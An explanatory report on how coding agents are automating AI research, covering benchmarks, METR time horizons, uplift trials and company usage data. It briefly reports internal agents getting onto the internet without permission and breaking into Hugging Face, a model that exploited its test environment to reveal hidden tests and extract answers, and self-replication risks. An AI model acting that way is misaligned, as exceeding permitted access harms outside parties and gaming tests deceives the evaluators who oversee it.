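# Coding agents and the focus of AI safety planning on automated AI research

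## What does it mean for AI to do AI research?

AI research automation means AI systems taking over the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. For decades it was mainly a subject for theorists. Between 2024 and 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help) went from finishing tasks of a few minutes to writing most of the code at the companies that build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These companies now pursue automation as a goal in itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

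Over the same period, the prospect of automated AI research became central to AI safety planning. The worry is that people will understand and control less of the research if AI systems do most of it, and will have less time to react to the results if it also goes faster. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably leans towards people already thinking about the subject. The interviewers found seven participants through published papers on it and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, and 157 of the 182 people they invited did not take part.

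### What people at an AI company do all day

Developers make a modern AI model by training a large neural network on text, code and other data, which can occupy a huge number of specialised chips for three months or more. They then train it further, often by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which is called reinforcement learning. Around each big training run, staff run many smaller experiments to test ideas before committing months of chip time ("compute") to them.

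Economists who track automation usually start from O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its closest entry to AI researcher is too vague to help; one listed task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, therefore made a list for this job in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

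For example, a team might suspect that the company's next model could make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Managers first *decide* whether the problem deserves people and chips that other teams also want. A researcher then *designs* a test of an idea, such as giving the model more practice on problems with checkable answers, and writes a specification. Engineers *build* the practice problems and the training code. They *run* the experiment, watching the training for signs of trouble, restarting it after a fault and keeping the cluster of chips busy. (Epoch AI also includes keeping finished models available to customers in this phase.) The team *analyzes* whether the model makes fewer mistakes in general or only got better at that particular test. Finally, someone *communicates* the finding in a memo or a meeting, and the managers decide what to work on next.

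Building is mostly coding. Running is also largely software work, because engineers monitor training through software and fix problems by changing software. Deciding, designing and communicating consist mainly of judgement, reading, argument and prose, and analysis falls in between. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by job title instead. Research engineers write experiment code, fix bugs, monitor runs and collect datasets, while research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and choose among ideas. The division is less clear for analysis, which the report generally assigns to engineers, although it leaves the interpretation of unexpected results to scientists.

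Coding takes up most of an AI researcher's time. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, eight researchers said that hypotheses come quickly while implementation is slow. Both steps are crucial. A tool that only writes and runs code could therefore take over a large part of a researcher's hours and still leave the researcher to choose the direction.

OpenAI's data on its own staff are consistent with this. The company sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's six phases. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. These shares are a crude measure of planning because they count tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and a decision to drop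 a project may take one sentence when its code took thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything, and at 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, with a person supervising and approving, and at 5 it works end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. They are also hard to add up, because an automated workforce may not need to do every task that a human one does. For example, agents that share results another way might not need a memo of key takeaways, so a low score for memo-writing would not limit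 them.

### Partial and full automation

People in the field use the same terms for very different amounts of automation. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" (research and development) for any use of AI that accelerates AI progress, and "full automation" only for a process that AI systems drive entirely. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human involvement, is at the fully automated end of this range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines RSI in this strict sense and adds that the company has not reached that point. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also uses RSI to mean automation that needs no human intervention.

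Others use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) more loosely. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who told *TIME* magazine that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already "a present phenomenon". In this sense, a company has RSI as soon as its current model helps write the code for the next one. RSI in the strict sense would be a much bigger event, so it matters which one a speaker means when claiming that RSI has begun.

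A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how far partial automation can go. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents repeatedly proposed and tested hypotheses and shared their findings with one another. They closed 97% of the gap over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute.

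The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people working for a week put in perhaps a tenth of those hours. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. The definition depends on who did what. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. On Epoch AI's scale, the experiments would rate a 4 or a 5 and the choice of problem close to 0.

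Under full automation, no person would have given the system the problem. The system would have had to recognize that weak supervision of strong models was worth the computing power, invent a way to measure progress, judge whether a method that works poorly on larger models was worth more effort, and then build the useful part into its successor. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a person telling an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and the system doing so on its own.

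Anthropic compares the distance between writing code and doing research to an engineer's career. A newcomer gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior engineers decide what the team should build next quarter. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to move along a similar path, from programming aid to autonomous researcher. One of them, a professor, thought commercial pressure would complete the shift, because companies would try to remove people from the process once they became the bottleneck.

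### Work behind closed doors

Much of this happens out of public view through internal deployment, which means a company's use of an AI system in its own work, often before any public release. Toner and colleagues found the practice common at the leading companies. A company might also decide never to release its best research model. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was competition. Another was that a company cannot use the same chips to serve customers and to do research, and one interviewee guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salary. Those who expected release said that investors want to see revenue.

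A safety rule that takes effect on the day a model is released may come too late. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, assigned to cybersecurity tests, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Companies set out their own rules for such situations in a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. On August 7, 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, and it restricted internal use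 of the model to research environments with higher security.

### The idea before 2023

The argument for worrying about AI that does AI research is about sixty years old. In an essay written in 1964 and published in 1966, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later recast this as the question of whether the gains from using thought to improve thought are large enough to speed up the next improvement. He and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea on a blog in 2008, with Hanson doubting that any single project could get so far ahead of everyone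 else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, titled after his word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet replied that diminishing returns or other basic constraints would stop the process from running away, and researchers still disagree about that. Older writing tends to describe the machine as a mind that rewrites itself, while newer writing describes something closer to a very large staff of engineers and scientists.

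### What planners worried about in 2023

The first lists of AI dangers to test for, which governments and companies drew up in 2023, mostly covered dangers other than automated AI research. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test for help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking ability and models that can copy themselves. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed that November, highlighted cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. OpenAI's first draft of the Preparedness Framework, in December, had four headings: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy.

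Most of those entries involve misuse by people. A model might talk a novice through making a pathogen, find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a hospital, or write propaganda that adapts to each reader. Self-copying was the exception, because there the danger came from the model. The fear was that an AI system could copy itself to outside computers and earn or steal the money to keep running, so that no one could switch it off. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers checked whether the model could do this and found it ineffective.

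According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. The report's subjects had changed little since 2023. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* (2025) lists them as biology and chemistry, cyber capabilities, model autonomy and political persuasion.

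OpenAI's 2023 list included AI research under model autonomy, as one of several things a sufficiently independent system might do.

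## How did coding agents become able to do research work?

In December 2023, OpenAI listed AI research among the things an independent model might one day do, but no model could do much of it then. GPT-4, the strongest public model that year, could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours.

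### From chatbots to agents

Early chatbots wrote short pieces of code, which people copied into a text editor and ran themselves. A coding agent is a similar model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model open files, run commands and read the output. The model can write a change, run the tests, see which ones failed and try again, over hundreds of steps. Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and by mid-2026 Anthropic's agents could hand hours of work to other agents.

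The models inside the scaffolds also changed. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and the leading companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can immediately check whether a program passes its tests. Epoch AI finds that its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that progress on METR's measurements sped up by 40% in October 2024. These dates only roughly match the arrival of the new methods, since the first is months before o1's release.

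Many steps in AI research have results that a computer can check, such as a faster program or a reproduced number, and agents have improved fastest on those steps. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so models get much less practice at choosing one.

### Benchmarks for coding and research

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers call it saturated when the best models score so close to the achievable maximum that the scores no longer separate them. That maximum is often below 100% because some problems contain mistakes.

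In SWE-bench, the standard test of practical programming, an agent receives the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report. It must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic, models went from low single-digit scores to saturation in two years.

CORE-Bench is closer to research. The agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the code and confirm the results. It doesn't need any ideas of its own. Much of the difficulty is getting someone else's software to work, which also takes up much of many researchers' time. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

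RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as getting the best possible small model out of a fixed amount of computing power. The problems are open-ended, so METR compared the agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. Given two hours, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts, but given 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick gains early and then stalled.

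In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), an agent has to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, writing its own code and redoing the experiments. The papers' authors helped write a checklist of 8,316 small requirements, and another model grades the agent's work against it. The best agent at the time scored about 21%. People with doctoral training in machine learning reached about 41% on a subset of three papers after 48 hours.

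PostTrainBench comes closest to a job that staff at an AI company do. The agent gets ten hours and one graphics chip to further train a small language model that has finished only its first stage of training, so that it does better on a given test. In the first results, agents improved the starting models a good deal, but their versions did much worse than the ones the models' developers had trained.

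Scores on SWE-bench and CORE-Bench no longer separate the leading models. The first results on the other three benchmarks are for agents that newer models have since replaced, so they are better evidence about 2024 and 2025 than about today. METR also uses RE-Bench tasks in a larger suite, but that suite has a saturation problem too.

### How METR measures a time horizon

It is hard to compare scores across benchmarks, because nobody can say how much harder one set of questions is than another. METR's solution is to express difficulty in human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

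1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. The easiest take a person a few seconds. One that takes about eight hours is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips.
2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take two, four and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.
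3. The model attempts each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The fitted value of h is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.

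The same curve also gives the horizon at other success rates. For example, if β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and got mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knows the code might need much less time.

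### The results so far

METR has measured models going back to 2019. The figures below are METR's estimates, some as reported by Lee and Anthropic. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 also appears in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
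| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) estimated that agents' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, was doubling about every seven months. If the trend held, agents would handle many week-long tasks within two to four years. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at about four months. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes how quickly progress outpaced her own forecast. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and the February estimate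 for Opus 4.6 was already half of that.

How soon agents can complete a month of work depends heavily on the doubling time. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so the horizon would have to grow from 12 hours by a factor of about 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. That takes about 15 months at four months per doubling and about 27 months at seven. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach 167 hours around May 2027 or May 2028. In an extrapolation they call tentative, Chan and colleagues estimate that months-long AI research projects will be automated in mid-2028.

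The starting point is just as uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Reaching a working month from 66 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months at the fast rate, while reaching it from 5.3 hours takes five doublings, or almost three years at the slow rate.

The fast rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised estimates that METR published in January 2026, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the companies' computing budgets. Companies can multiply the computing power they use for it many times over in a year only while that amount is small.

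In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to include uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could change more if METR's stronger human testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

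Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in time horizon is therefore much easier from three minutes to thirty than from thirty minutes to five hours. Models made the easier gain during 2024, between Claude Opus 3 and o1, so the table probably overstates that year's progress. This problem does not affect the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours over the following 14 months.

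### Running out of long tasks

METR's method only works if the model fails some of the tasks, because the failures set the upper limit of the estimate. Without enough of them, the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Choosing a different but reasonable curve can lower recent horizons by up to 35%. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about eight or about 20 hours.

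METR had already added longer tasks in January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that winter, describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The entry "at least 16 hours" in the table therefore reflects the limits of the suite as much as the ability of the model.

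Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. METR can estimate the human time instead of measuring it, as it already does for many of its longest tasks, but this makes the results noisier. Another problem is that few month-long projects are self-contained, with a fixed goal and a result that a computer can mark. The goal changes along the way, other people get involved, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

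Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model submitted code that exploited the test environment to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

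For newer models, METR has relied more on judgement. In a quick evaluation in June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It also misread some nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

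In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Progress was still exponential on tasks with checkable results.

### Speeding up code and choosing the next step

Anthropic has two tests of its own that are closer to a researcher's daily work. In one, which it repeats for every new model, the agent receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. The agent repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and a fixed set of checks confirms that it still works correctly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to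 make it 4 times faster.

The 52-fold speedup doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have usually removed the worst inefficiencies from code that runs on thousands of chips. The comparison between models is more useful because the starting code and the checks stay the same. It shows a very large improvement in eleven months on one kind of work, where the goal is a single number and the agent can measure its progress after every change. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people a similar job and found a smaller gain from better models. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours.

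Anthropic's other test measures judgement. Its staff reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course. Various Claude models received the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, with access to the rest of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The proposals from Opus 4.5, from November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

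The researcher had chosen poorly at every one of these moments, so a score of 51% means that Opus 4.5 failed to improve on a known mistake in almost half the cases. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a project can't tell which kind of moment it is, so always following the model would replace many good decisions along with the bad ones. The judge was also a Claude model, and it compared proposals without anyone carrying them out. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, because every model faced the same moments.

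### Passing a test and producing usable work

In March 2026, Whitfill and colleagues at METR found that project maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source program, rejected half of the SWE-bench patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to code quality and violations of the projects' conventions. A human contributor usually gets comments and a second chance, so some of the rejected patches may have needed only small changes. Even so, SWE-bench scores overstate how much of an agent's code a project could use as it stands. In its own work, METR also found that agents' performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

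Agents trail human professionals by more in work outside programming, but the gap is narrowing quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about double the score of Opus 4.8. Few of these projects resemble AI research, but they test whether an agent's work would satisfy a client, not whether it passes automated checks.

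Epoch AI tried something closer to research by giving six leading models real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A single pass mark doesn't show how close the models came or whether the gap is closing. The result does show that the models with the highest scores on ordinary benchmarks are not yet competent research employees.

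Some agents have produced complete pieces of research. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference, so this is only an early sign that such systems can be capable researchers. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

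The same divide appears in METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reviewed before publication. METR (2026) considers the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results and, with less confidence, unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

METR's November tests included work that no program can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two examples. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI, which is part of METR researchers' own job, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year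 earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

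## How much is AI speeding up research inside the companies?

Benchmarks measure what an agent can do alone on preselected tasks. How much AI speeds up a company's research depends on uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise the output or speed of a human researcher or engineer. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can watch the same person do the same work with and without the tools.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

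A randomized trial gets around this by randomly choosing which work gets the tools. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with sixteen experienced open-source programmers, paying them $150 an hour. Each programmer described the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the programmer recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers thought AI had cut the time by about 20%.

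The trial involved few people, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they used. Its finding about self-reports has held up better. Professionals who had just done the work misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points and got the direction wrong, so surveys that ask people how much AI helps them deserve some suspicion.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. This time the returning programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

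Some developers refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Because AI helps most on such tasks, leaving them out makes it look less useful than it is. Another participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI.

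It also became unclear how many hours to count for each task, because programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once. METR believes that AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw numbers show, but it can't say by how much.

In its later experiment with Fable 5, METR gave everyone the same fixed task, which stops people from choosing what to submit. METR's *Notes* list other approaches. In one, METR analyzed 5,305 records of its staff's Claude Code sessions to find an upper limit on the gains. In another, it separated human from AI contributions to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

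### What technical workers report

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more the work is worth to the worker, their team or their managers. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day. The gain in speed is very large, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

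The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. The median answers to three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. On one of these questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR's trial, which found that programmers were slower with AI, covered March 2025 but tested different people.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked into seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work.

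Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. This is consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because an employer captures most of the value of an employee's extra work.

### What the companies' records show

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from their own systems. These cover much more work than a trial or a survey, but the companies chose what to measure and what to publish.

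As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it was about eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

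Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic probably would not have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were useful but worth less to the company than four years of its most important work.

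Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. METR suspects that people answering such polls still count projects they would not have done without AI. METR (2026) had already given little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic expects the true figure for March to be somewhat below 4x.

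*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that true 4x productivity would mean Anthropic could do equally well without any AI if every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considers this very unlikely.

OpenAI tracks how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

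These figures measure how much work people give to agents, and only indirectly how much they get back. If a researcher has four agents try the same fix and keeps one result, OpenAI counts all four agents' time. Other records are closer to research itself. The number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers asked for technical help less often in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came.

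OpenAI's data also show that agents still need human help. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

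OpenAI published newer data in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A company that hands the monitoring to agents will save a lot of staff time, but the hard engineering left to its staff will still hold up its projects.

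### From more code to more research

Suppose that a project takes a researcher eight hours, half of it coding and half of it everything else, such as reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. AI then makes the coding eight times faster. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes four hours, so the project takes four and a half hours instead of eight. The general formula is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

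so the researcher finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain could not exceed 2x, because the other four hours would remain.

This calculation assumes fixed proportions, so every project needs the same amount of code and the same amount of other work. But then the amount of code would also go up only 1.8-fold, because the researcher would finish 1.8 times as many projects. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per person, not in coding speed. That increase is impossible with fixed proportions and coding as half the job, so Anthropic's staff must be writing far more code for each hour of other work than they used to.

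They could have good reasons to. A researcher who once spent an afternoon working out which of five settings to test can now have an agent write the code to test all five, so that code replaces some of the thinking. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what eight times the code implies about uplift if people divide their time sensibly. The simplest, called Cobb-Douglas, is

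research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β to one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Doubling the code then raises research output by the square root of two, about 1.4x, even with no change in anything else. Eight times the code is three doublings, so the uplift is √8, or about 2.8x.

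Cobb-Douglas assumes that code can substitute for other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried a more general model in which a parameter, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 0 the two must be used in fixed proportions, and substitution gets easier as σ rises. For each value of σ, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become to explain eight times as much code.

| σ | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
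|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The estimated uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free many hours for the rest of the job. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because people shift most of their day into coding. The estimates are this close partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ in these models almost cancels out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is close to eight.

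Kwa gets lower figures, between about 2.3x and 2.7x, when he assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. All of these estimates cover only coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise to 3.2x.

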